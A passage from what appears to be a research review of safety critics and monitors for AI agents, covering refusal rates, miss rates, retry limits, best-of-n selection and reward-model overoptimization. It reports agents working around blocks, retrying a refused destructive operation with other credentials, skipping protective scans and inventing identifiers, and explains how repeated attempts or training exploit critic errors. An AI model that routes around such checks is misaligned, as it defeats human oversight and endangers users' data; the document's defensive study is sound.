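| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up early. The last row counts only failed runs that were among the shortest tenth for their task, so a run in which the agent worked for an hour and then stopped to explain the obstacle would count as a wrong solution. The agents also had no user to ask.

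Many agents kept trying after a refusal. Runs that hit the network block had an average of 10.5 network refusals, although some of these may have been automatic retries by installation programs. Davidovich and colleagues also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy and read all 200 records. The agent's median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. They attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent couldn't download it. The success rate held at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

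These workarounds stayed within the policy, which restricted methods rather than results. The same persistence is less desirable when the critic is meant to block the result itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a gate in front of destructive operations, which refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of those steps, the gate refused the same operation seven times while the agent tried different credentials. The agent apparently mistook the refusal for a login problem, and it then described its attempts openly in its report to the user.

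### Actions that never reach the critic

Both coding products exempt some actions from review by design, such as edits inside the project folder in auto mode and anything the sandbox permits in Auto-review. Their critics cannot stop these actions, so neither meets the requirement that a reference monitor check every action.

The exempt actions have other safeguards, which differ between the products. Codex's sandbox limits what an action can do while it runs, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review would never examine its actions. Claude Code's exemption for edits relies on the user being able to inspect them afterwards, which helps only if somebody does so before the edit has an effect.

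Ji and colleagues measured the gap in auto mode independently. In their test with deliberately ambiguous requests, 93 file edits skipped the classifier, and 51 of them were dangerous. The effect on the overall miss rate is easy to calculate. Let *u* be the share of dangerous actions that skip the critic and *m* the critic's miss rate on those it reviews. Then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

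In this test, 51 of the 142 dangerous actions skipped the classifier, so *u* was 36%. The classifier missed 70% of the rest, so the overall miss rate was 81%. Even with a perfect classifier, the miss rate would have been 36%. If the classifier had reviewed every edit and missed dangerous edits at the same rate as dangerous commands, the overall miss rate would only have fallen to 70%.

The size of the gap depended on the task. When the agent was cleaning up stored files, 49 of the 78 misses were edits. When it was cleaning up branches, it used only commands that reach the classifier, and the classifier still missed 17 of 22 dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using whatever tool was convenient, not trying to evade review. In their test environment, an edit to a project file could have the same effect as a command. Most software projects probably contain fewer such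 files.

A monitor that reviews every tool call can still miss harm that an agent does through its text replies. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a monitor whose rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it releases a call only if the rules allow it. In tests where attackers tried to misuse customer-service and travel agents, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without the monitor and 30.2% with it.

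LeanGuard refuses any tool whose effects it can't model, which avoids the kind of gap Ji and colleagues found. But refusing by default can also keep agents from completing harmless tasks. In a version of the test where the agents had no permission to change any records, they completed 12.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 53.1% without the monitor. Most of the loss came from tasks that required changing a record.

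### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) studies what happens to whole tasks when a critic refuses individual actions. The researchers ran 2,970 episodes of the airline and shop tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest arrangement, the model called tools directly. In the others, it also wrote a plan before each step and acted as the critic of each proposal. One version of the critic had only general instructions, and the other also had the company's rules. After a refusal, the agent received the critic's reason and could revise its proposal.

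A task counted as a success if the database ended in the right state. Sah and colleagues divided the successes into safe ones, in which the agent broke no rules, and unsafe ones. The table compares agents without a critic with agents whose critic had the company's rules.

| Model | Tasks | Safe success, no critic | Safe success, critic | Unsafe success, no critic | Unsafe success, critic | Tokens used with critic |
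|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B | Shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 2.0 times |

The extra tokens are the "verifier tax" in the paper's title. Some of them come from planning rather than checking, because only the agents with a critic wrote plans.

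The study's best-known figure is that the critic intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals in the shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B. This is hard to reconcile with the second row of the table, where unsafe success barely changed. The rule for repeated refusals explains little of the discrepancy. After three refusals in a row, the harness ran the agent's last proposal anyway, so the critic could delay an action but not permanently block it. However, this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a critic, and only one of the 28 ended in success, whereas there were about 72 unsafe successes in the shop tasks with this model and this critic alone.

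The critic must therefore have approved most of the actions that broke the rules, and the audit of the episodes suggests why. In 93.7% of this model's shop episodes, the agent used an identifier, such as a customer or order number, that it had made up or that came from no record it had retrieved. In one episode without a critic, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up an account under an invented name and zip code. A critic that only reads text has trouble catching this, because an invented order number looks like a real one and the text doesn't record where it came from. The 94.1% figure presumably leaves out most of these violations.

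The only clear improvement was for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, where its safe success rate rose by four percentage points and its unsafe success rate fell by about seven. The critic with only general instructions did at least as well there, with a safe success rate of 5.3% and an unsafe success rate of 20.7%, so adding the company's rules to the critic's prompt doesn't seem to have helped.

### Stalling or searching for a bypass?

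In this study, safe success was close to zero both with and without a critic, so the critic's refusals can't have caused the low rate. The agents also took about as many unsafe shortcuts without a critic as with one, except for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, which took more without one. These results don't support the description of the study in the abstract of Dantas and colleagues' survey, which says that few tasks ended safely because the agents "found other unsafe routes" once the critic blocked them.

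After a refusal, the agents usually made a proposal that the critic accepted but still failed to finish the task. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85% of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative and looped or stalled until it ran out of turns. More than 95% of refusals were followed by a proposal that the critic accepted, so the agents weren't usually repeating the refused proposal word for word.

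Even this may say more about the models than about refusals. Across all the episodes with a critic, the success rates, safe and unsafe together, were:

- 21.3% when there were no refusals and no tool errors
- 18.7% when there were refusals only
- 13.1% when there were tool errors only, such as a badly formatted call
- 7.7% when there were both

An agent that fails four times out of five without refusals will also fail most of the time after one. The comparison isn't controlled, because harder tasks may lead to more refusals, but it gives little reason to think that refusals alone caused many failures. Allowing more turns didn't help much either. In a separate test on the shop tasks, doubling the limit from 15 turns to 30 raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it to 80 brought no further improvement.

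Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication. Sah and colleagues expect that larger models might recover differently, and the results for Agent-C, the monitor that checks the order of tool calls, suggest that they do. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed slightly more τ-bench tasks within the rules when Agent-C could refuse their calls.

### When interrupting an agent helps

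A refusal can also spoil a task that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a critic that predicts whether the agent will fail its task, which makes it closer to a feasibility critic than a safety critic. The critic is a small language model that reads each step. When it puts the chance of failure above 60%, the system intervenes, at most three times per task. Depending on the experiment, the system either undoes the last action and lets the agent try again, or keeps the action and adds a warning.

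To find out whether this helps, a developer runs the same *N* tasks with and without the critic. Suppose *F* tasks fail without it, and *C* of those succeed with it. The other *S* tasks succeed without it, and *B* of those fail with it. The change in the success rate is then (*C* − *B*) / *N*. Three rates make this easier to interpret:

- the baseline failure rate, *p* = *F* / *N*
- the recovery rate, *r* = *C* / *F*, the share of failing tasks that the critic rescues
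- the disruption rate, *d* = *B* / *S*, the share of successful tasks that it spoils

Since *C* / *N* equals *p* × *r* and *B* / *N* equals (1 − *p*) × *d*, the change is

gain = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

The gain is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*), so interrupting an agent that usually succeeds can do much more harm than good.

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks with the model Qwen-3-8B, *r* was about 0.12 and *d* about 0.56, so the critic helps only when *p* is above 0.56 / 0.68, or about 0.82. The agent failed 89% of these tasks, so the predicted gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points. If the agent had failed only half of its tasks, with the same *r* and *d*, the critic would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. The value of *d* is uncertain,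 though, because the agent succeeded on only about one task in nine, which leaves few successes from which to estimate it.

### An accurate critic that made things worse

The critic in this study predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen step from a failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen step from a successful run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

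On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence, the same critic affected three agents differently. GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 percentage points, depending on the intervention method, and Qwen-3-8B lost between 2 and 7. Even with the best intervention method, MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to 38.5%, a loss of about 26 points. The critic was a little less accurate on MiniMax's runs, with an AUROC of 0.90, but that difference is hardly enough to explain the drop.

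Nearly all the damage followed interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was already on its way to a correct answer. After one action was undone, the agent would often drop the right answer and start an unnecessary search. The search triggered further interruptions until the system had used all three, and the agent often failed to recover even with plenty of steps left. AUROC measures how well the critic ranks runs, so it doesn't capture how an agent reacts to being interrupted.

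Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic would have raised success on HotpotQA by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. The system would then interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* × *r*. MiniMax failed 36% of the questions, so a gain of 4.0 points means it recovered from about one failure in nine. Letting an agent finish two attempts and then picking the better one had a higher ceiling, between 6.7 and 11 points, but that isn't an option for an agent whose first attempt may delete something.

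The formula counts only completed tasks, so it isn't enough to decide whether a safety critic is worth having. Stopping an agent from deleting a customer database is a success even if the agent then gets nothing done. Safety critics for coding agents also interrupt far less often than this one did. For them, the useful part of the formula is *d*, because it measures the harm done by a false alarm. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating all three rates on 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on, but the estimates may not carry over to other models or kinds of task.

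### Giving a reason

Both coding products send the critic's reason back to the agent. Sankar and colleagues tested how much this helps, using five Qwen models on a newer version of τ-bench. In one condition, LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not run. In the other, it returned the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

| | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
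|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When refusals came with a reason, the agents repeated themselves less and met the missing requirement more often. Recovery was still rare, at 9.1%, but the highest possible rate is below 100% because some refused actions have no permitted version. For example, an agent that stops trying to cancel a non-refundable ticket has behaved correctly. The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. Four of the five models completed more tasks when given reasons, while the largest completed fewer, mostly because of tasks where it never received a refusal.

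More explanation can help one model and hurt another. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation, Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The agent can also ignore the reason. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studied agents whose tasks included a protective step, such as scanning a report before uploading it. When that step was made to fail, the agent went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs. In 68 runs of a follow-up experiment, the agent kept planning the unprotected action after receiving a truthful message that the check had failed. The paper's remedy, ARGUS, ties the scan requirement to the upload itself instead of to a particular series of steps. The agent may use a different scanner, but the upload doesn't run without a valid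 scan. No unprotected action got through in 576 runs with this enforcement, compared with 97 violations in the runs without it.

Caper, a system by Wu and colleagues, tries out commands in a sandbox. When it rolls one back, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to choose something safer and not retry the same operation in another form. On 682 tasks with a built-in risk, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six other systems. The share of tasks completed safely was about the same as without any critic, which suggests that many tasks that would have ended in harm were left unfinished instead.

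### Offering another action

A critic can supply an allowed action instead of explaining what was wrong. Shields and the fallback policy in ReGuard do this for cars and robots. For tool calls, LeanGuard includes a program that searches for a small change to the refused call and proves that the rules permit the result. For example, if an agent tries to spend 70 units when only 40 remain in the budget, the program can propose spending 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

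Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to a wrong value in the call, and the program repaired 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. For the other refusals, the agent needed to complete an earlier step, get the customer's approval or use a different tool, or it should have ended the attempt.

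The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on live tasks is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call by itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but the agents that found the repair may have had easier tasks. The proof also covers only the rules, so the developer has to define which changes preserve the request. For example, a customer who wanted the refund on a gift card may not be happy to receive it on a credit card.

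Ma and colleagues tested live assistance in a version of ARGUS that helped the agent find a permitted route after blocking an action. When a service had failed, the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed with all protections in place was 22.2 percentage points higher with this help than with blocking alone. The benefit varied between models.

### Checking where a value came from

In the verifier-tax study, the critic did not notice the invented identifiers, so giving reasons or alternatives would not have solved the main problem. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result. The check would not need a language model's judgment, and it would give the agent an obvious next step, which is to look up the identifier.

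They haven't tested the proposal. A working version would also have to accept details the customer supplied, such as an email address, and it couldn't check whether a genuine order number belonged to the right person. LeanGuard checks this by reading the order's owner from the shop's database. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped on the customer-service tasks, 268 concerned something the customer didn't own. CaMeL's labels, which follow each value through a program, are a more thorough version of the same approach.

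### Limits on retries

If the agent keeps proposing refused actions, at some point the harness has to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen similar limits.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction sent with a refusal | Find a safer path and don't route around the block | Continue only with a materially safer alternative, or stop and ask |
| Limit | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
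| At the limit | Manual approval; if no user is present, the process ends | The turn ends with a warning |
| If the user disagrees | The user can switch modes or run the command personally | The user can approve that exact action for one retry, which the critic reviews again |

Codex distinguishes a refusal from a review that timed out, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

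The limits interrupt an agent that is pushing toward a result the user wouldn't want, and they end loops that waste money. Sah and colleagues' results support a low limit. In their 28 episodes with three refusals in a row, the critic gave the same reason each time, so a fourth or fifth attempt would probably have failed as well. It matters more that the agent stops when it reaches the limit. Both commercial products halt the agent at that point, but Sah and colleagues' harness ran the last refused proposal.

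In a long session, false alarms alone can reach a limit on total refusals. At auto mode's published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would reach 20 mistaken refusals after about 5,000 harmless actions. The user would then have to approve actions by hand, or the session would end if no user was present. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, sessions started with the command for running without a user begin in manual mode, so a developer has to choose auto mode for them.

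### Handing over to a person

An agent should stop when no permitted action would complete the task. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that a next step should follow, and describes three. If the request is missing a detail, the agent asks for only that detail and states what it will do with the answer. If the agent is unsure about a fact, it makes one limited check, such as querying a system again. If it lacks the authority, or the check doesn't settle the matter, it hands the decision to a person.

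Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next. For a few kinds of action, such as sending code or secrets outside the company, auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks it to in the conversation. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

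A handover works only if the person can make a real decision. Users approve nearly all routine permission prompts, and they may approve one that shows only a refused command out of the same habit. *Designing for Doubt* says the agent should give the person what they need to take over, not just report that it failed. For the old branches, the agent would list the ones that matched, who last worked on each, and which contain changes that exist nowhere else. It would also ask what it should have asked at the start, whether the user meant the remote branches at all.

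## When do a critic's errors become exploitable?

A critic's miss rate is how often it wrongly approves actions from a fixed set of dangerous ones. The rate becomes misleading once something selects the actions that the critic gets wrong. Repeated attempts can do this, since even an agent that must stop after three refusals gives the critic three chances to make a mistake. So can a program that generates many proposals and runs the one with the best score, or training that rewards the proposer for the critic's approval. Unlike an attack from outside, these don't require any intent to fool the critic.

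*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is unrelated to the proposal's content, as if a coin toss occasionally turned a refusal into an approval. A systematic error depends on some property of the proposal, so similar proposals get the same wrong verdict. A proposer can get past a critic with random errors by repeating a proposal until it is approved. Systematic errors are more dangerous when the proposer can learn, because it can learn to make proposals with the right property, and these may pass every time.

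### Repeated attempts

Take the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode on real overeager actions. If an agent keeps proposing a dangerous action and the critic's verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − 0.83<sup>*n*</sup>

This gives 43% for three attempts and 84% for ten.

Verdicts on similar proposals are rarely independent, though. If the agent repeats a command, the critic receives almost the same input and will usually return the same verdict. In the extreme case, the critic always misses the same 17% of dangerous actions and always catches the rest, so the chance that a dangerous action gets through stays at 17% however often the agent retries it. A more realistic critic might miss 5% of the easiest four-fifths of dangerous actions and 65% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they also average 17%.

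| Dangerous actions | Miss rate per attempt | Passes within 3 attempts | Passes within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 17% | 43% | 84% |
| Easy to recognize (four-fifths) | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Hard to recognize (one-fifth) | 65% | 96% | almost 100% |
| Easy and hard together | 17% on average | 31% | 52% |

A test that submits each action once gives 17% for both the top and bottom rows, so a developer has to submit the same action many times to tell them apart. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a related problem with unsafe outputs from language models. It drew 100 samples in each test condition, and estimates from only the first few were close to zero, which was far too optimistic.

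Attempts at ordinary tasks cluster in the same way. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents completed between 39% and 67% of 20-request chains per attempt, depending on the model. If the chains were equally hard and the attempts independent, the weakest agent would have completed 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. The agents actually completed between 60% and 84%.

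The simple calculation can also give too low a result, and does so by a wide margin for the hard fifth of actions in the table. It also does so if the agent revises its proposal after each refusal, perhaps only looking for something that works, and the critic has more trouble with each new version. Miss rates of 17%, 30% and 45% on three successive versions would give a 68% chance that at least one passes.

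Small models may not revise much. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small agents that often repeat the exact same call right after it fails. Telling them not to repeat it lowered the rate of exact repeats by 17 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a 44-point fall to a 12-point rise.

### Retrying until something passes

Many systems retry on purpose, generating proposals until the critic accepts one. If the critic sometimes accepts bad proposals, this has a ceiling. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are good and *m* the critic's miss rate, and suppose the critic accepts every good proposal. The share of accepted proposals that are good is then

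*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*)

The share of accepted proposals that are good doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the critic misses 17% of bad proposals, 85% of accepted proposals are good when half of all proposals are good, but only 24% are when one in twenty is. On that harder task, a system that accepts the first proposal to pass and gives up after ten has a 21% chance of accepting a good one and a 69% chance of accepting a bad one.

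*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. The critic was the benchmark's original set of tests, which missed some bugs, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined which programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

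Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong programs. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The models solved the easy tasks early, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

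The formula above explains why. If a bad proposal costs *c* times as much as a good one is worth, submitting another proposal pays only if

*p* > *c* × *m* × (1 − *p*)

With *c* = 4 and *m* = 17%, *p* must be above about 40%. Every refusal is some evidence that *p* is low on this task, so a few refusals in a row can justify stopping.

The models in that study are old, and current models would solve most of those tasks on the first attempt. A better proposer raises *p*, which raises the ceiling, but it may also raise *m*. Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that wrong programs from more capable models were more likely to pass the tests.

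### Why the best-scored proposal tends to be overrated

In best-of-*n* selection, a system generates several proposals and runs the one with the highest score, instead of accepting the first that passes. Suppose a critic scores five plans, with errors that average zero.

| Plan | True value | Critic's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | −6 | 64 |
| B | 65 | +1 | 66 |
| C | 60 | −2 | 58 |
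| D | 55 | +14 | 69 |
| E | 50 | −7 | 43 |

The system runs plan D because the critic overrated it by 14 points. D is actually the second-worst plan. A plan can get the highest score by being good or by being overrated, so the winner tends to be somewhat overrated even though the critic is right on average.

The more plans a critic scores, the more it tends to overrate the one it scores highest. If all the plans are equally good and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring plan is overrated by about 12 points on average among 5 plans, 15 among 10 and 25 among 100.

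When the plans differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where true values and errors are both normal and independent of each other. For errors that average zero, a plan with score *x* has an expected true value of

*μ* + (*x* − *μ*) × V<sub>true</sub> / (V<sub>true</sub> + V<sub>error</sub>)

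where *μ* is the average value and V<sub>true</sub> and V<sub>error</sub> are the variances of the true values and the errors. If the variances are equal, half of the lead is error, so a plan that scores 80 when the average is 60 is worth 70 on average.

In this case, choosing the highest score still helps. The user gets less than the score predicted but more than a random choice would give, and plan D was bad luck. Selection does harm on average only when the critic's errors favor bad proposals or when a few errors are very large.

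### Learned critics in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has had this problem for decades. In actor-critic methods, the actor is a policy that chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total reward each action will lead to. These estimates are used to train the actor, not to approve or refuse its actions, so the actor becomes more likely to choose actions the critic overrates.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), which cites a 1993 analysis by Thrun and Schwartz, demonstrates the effect in a simulation. It added zero-mean noise to the value estimates of a learner that always uses the highest one, and the estimates settled above the true optimum. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) also found clear overestimation on simulated robots, and warned that a small error in each update can build up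 over many updates. Its remedy is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. However, *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the lower estimate can be too low. An agent may then avoid good actions.

A learned safety critic estimates the probability of failure, so its dangerous error is to underestimate it. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic to overestimate this probability. Alongside the usual training on observed failures, they push the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore becomes most cautious about actions the policy now favors but has rarely tried, where the critic has the least evidence.

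Before each step, the agent samples actions from its policy and keeps only those with an estimated risk below a threshold. In practice, it draws 100 and takes the one with the lowest estimate. This best-of-*n* selection would favor actions whose risk is underestimated if the critic were not biased toward overestimating risk. If no action is below the threshold, the agent still takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so the threshold can't prevent it from acting.

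Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update, and the bound falls as the critic overestimates the risk of failure more. In five simulated robot tasks, their method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It can't eliminate them, because the critic needs examples of failure to learn from. Overestimating the risk also slows learning, though only slightly in their analysis.

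When the agent takes an action that this kind of critic misjudged, the outcome goes into the critic's training data. This gives it an advantage over most critics of language agents, which are trained once before deployment and repeat the same mistake until somebody notices.

### When a ranking follows a veto

A system can veto unsafe proposals and then rank the rest, as the one that Ramesh and Huang tested does. But if the veto comes from a learned critic, a few dangerous proposals still get through, and they may then rank highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) work out how bad this can get in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Suppose one proposal in 100 is dangerous but passes the veto, and these proposals always outrank the safe ones. The chance that the system picks a dangerous one from *n* proposals is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 1% for a single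 proposal, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Their experiment with language models had milder results. A model wrote 256 answers to each of several hundred harmful requests, a safety model removed the answers it judged unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. An unsafe answer won 9.1% of the time with one candidate and 13.4% of the time with 256. With a different reward model, the rate fell to 6.8%. The answers and the safety model were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the reward models ranked the unsafe answers that the safety model missed. The safety model's miss rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how often an unsafe answer wins.

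In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's robot model. The model proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts what each would do, and the system runs the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues added errors to the simulator, such as noise in object positions or an arm that responds too strongly. The table gives averages over 60 simulated tasks.

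| Proposals per decision | Critic | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none needed | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 | with errors | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 | exact | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Even the flawed critic was slightly better than none, but results on some tasks got worse as the number of proposals grew. In five tasks involving a simulated person, the critic's predictions overstated how strongly an arm responded. Raising the number of proposals from 30 to 75 in these tasks lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues picked out these tasks because they showed the effect strongly.

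They also tested vetoing every movement that the noisy critic predicted to be unsafe, then ranking the rest by progress alone. With 5 proposals per decision, there were 95 decisions in which the system chose an unsafe movement that the critic had missed. With 75 proposals, there were 161. The critic had predicted no violation in any of these cases, so applying its predictions more strictly could not have helped.

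Both groups tried making the selection less aggressive. Khattar and colleagues pick at random, with better odds for higher scores. When the critic underestimated the arm's response, this lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2% and improved safe completion. The best amount of randomness depended on the type of error, which a developer may not know. Wachi and colleagues limit how far the choice can depart from a random pick among the proposals that passed, and prove a bound on the risk that holds for any number of proposals. With the better reward model, however, this method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score.

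### Over-optimized reward models

The classic measurements of this effect come from Gao and colleagues' work on chatbots. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a critic that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Measuring how optimization affects the true quality of answers would require a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimized a language model against each of the smaller ones.

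They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With *d* for its square root, the gold reward followed

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*) for best-of-*n* selection

*R*(*d*) = *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*) for reinforcement learning

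where *α* and *β* depend on the small reward model. The gold reward rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the small model's score continues to rise. For best-of-*n* selection the peak is at *d* = *α* / (2*β*). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, for example, it would be at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The gap between the two rewards was similar for the two language model sizes they tested.

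The formula for independent normal errors can't explain the fall in gold reward. If those were the only errors, more optimization would always increase the gold reward, though by less than it increased the score. The small reward models must therefore have had other errors, such as larger ones on answers unlike their training data.

Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings and began to explain where the peak lies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes theoretical work from the same year that found best-of-*n* selection may stop improving as *n* grows if the original model doesn't cover good answers well enough.

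Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimization has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted dependence on *M* well. It implies that data buys protection slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons increased √log *M* by only 40%.

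Other researchers changed the selection rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. In its experiments, performance under ordinary best-of-*n* selection rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, while the cautious version kept improving. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that a simple variant removes the problem when success is measured by win rate in pairwise comparisons. Win rate is a reasonable goal for a chatbot but is less useful for a safety critic, because it doesn't measure how bad each loss is.

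### Training on the critic's verdicts

Best-of-*n* selection doesn't change the proposer. But if the critic's verdict is the reward in training, every approval makes similar outputs more likely, even when the critic should have rejected the output.

Random errors mostly slow this training down. On average, a bad output earns a reward equal to the miss rate *m*, and a good one earns 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The proposer can learn from the difference, 1 − *m* − *f*. With auto mode's published rates, this would be about 0.83, so training would lose about 17% of its signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mainly delay learning, although they also lower the final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

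Systematic misses can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic problems, using an exact checker to which they had added errors. False alarms only delayed training, even in a case where the checker at first rejected nearly every correct answer, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections. Misses that the models could learn to trigger sometimes stopped progress early and sometimes destroyed the models' ability to do the task. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in this study was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% in a run that stalled and 0.6% in one that collapsed.

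A checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training against it went. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors, but training against it went worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker pushed the models toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

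With the checker that accepted near misses on both sides, the miss rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The checker then accepted nearly everything, so its approval no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A critic therefore loses its value as an independent check when it also supplies the reward. A miss rate measured before training applies to the old proposer, and training has since favored outputs that the critic wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi review studies from 2025 which found that models trained against another model's verdicts can learn to get its approval without doing the task.

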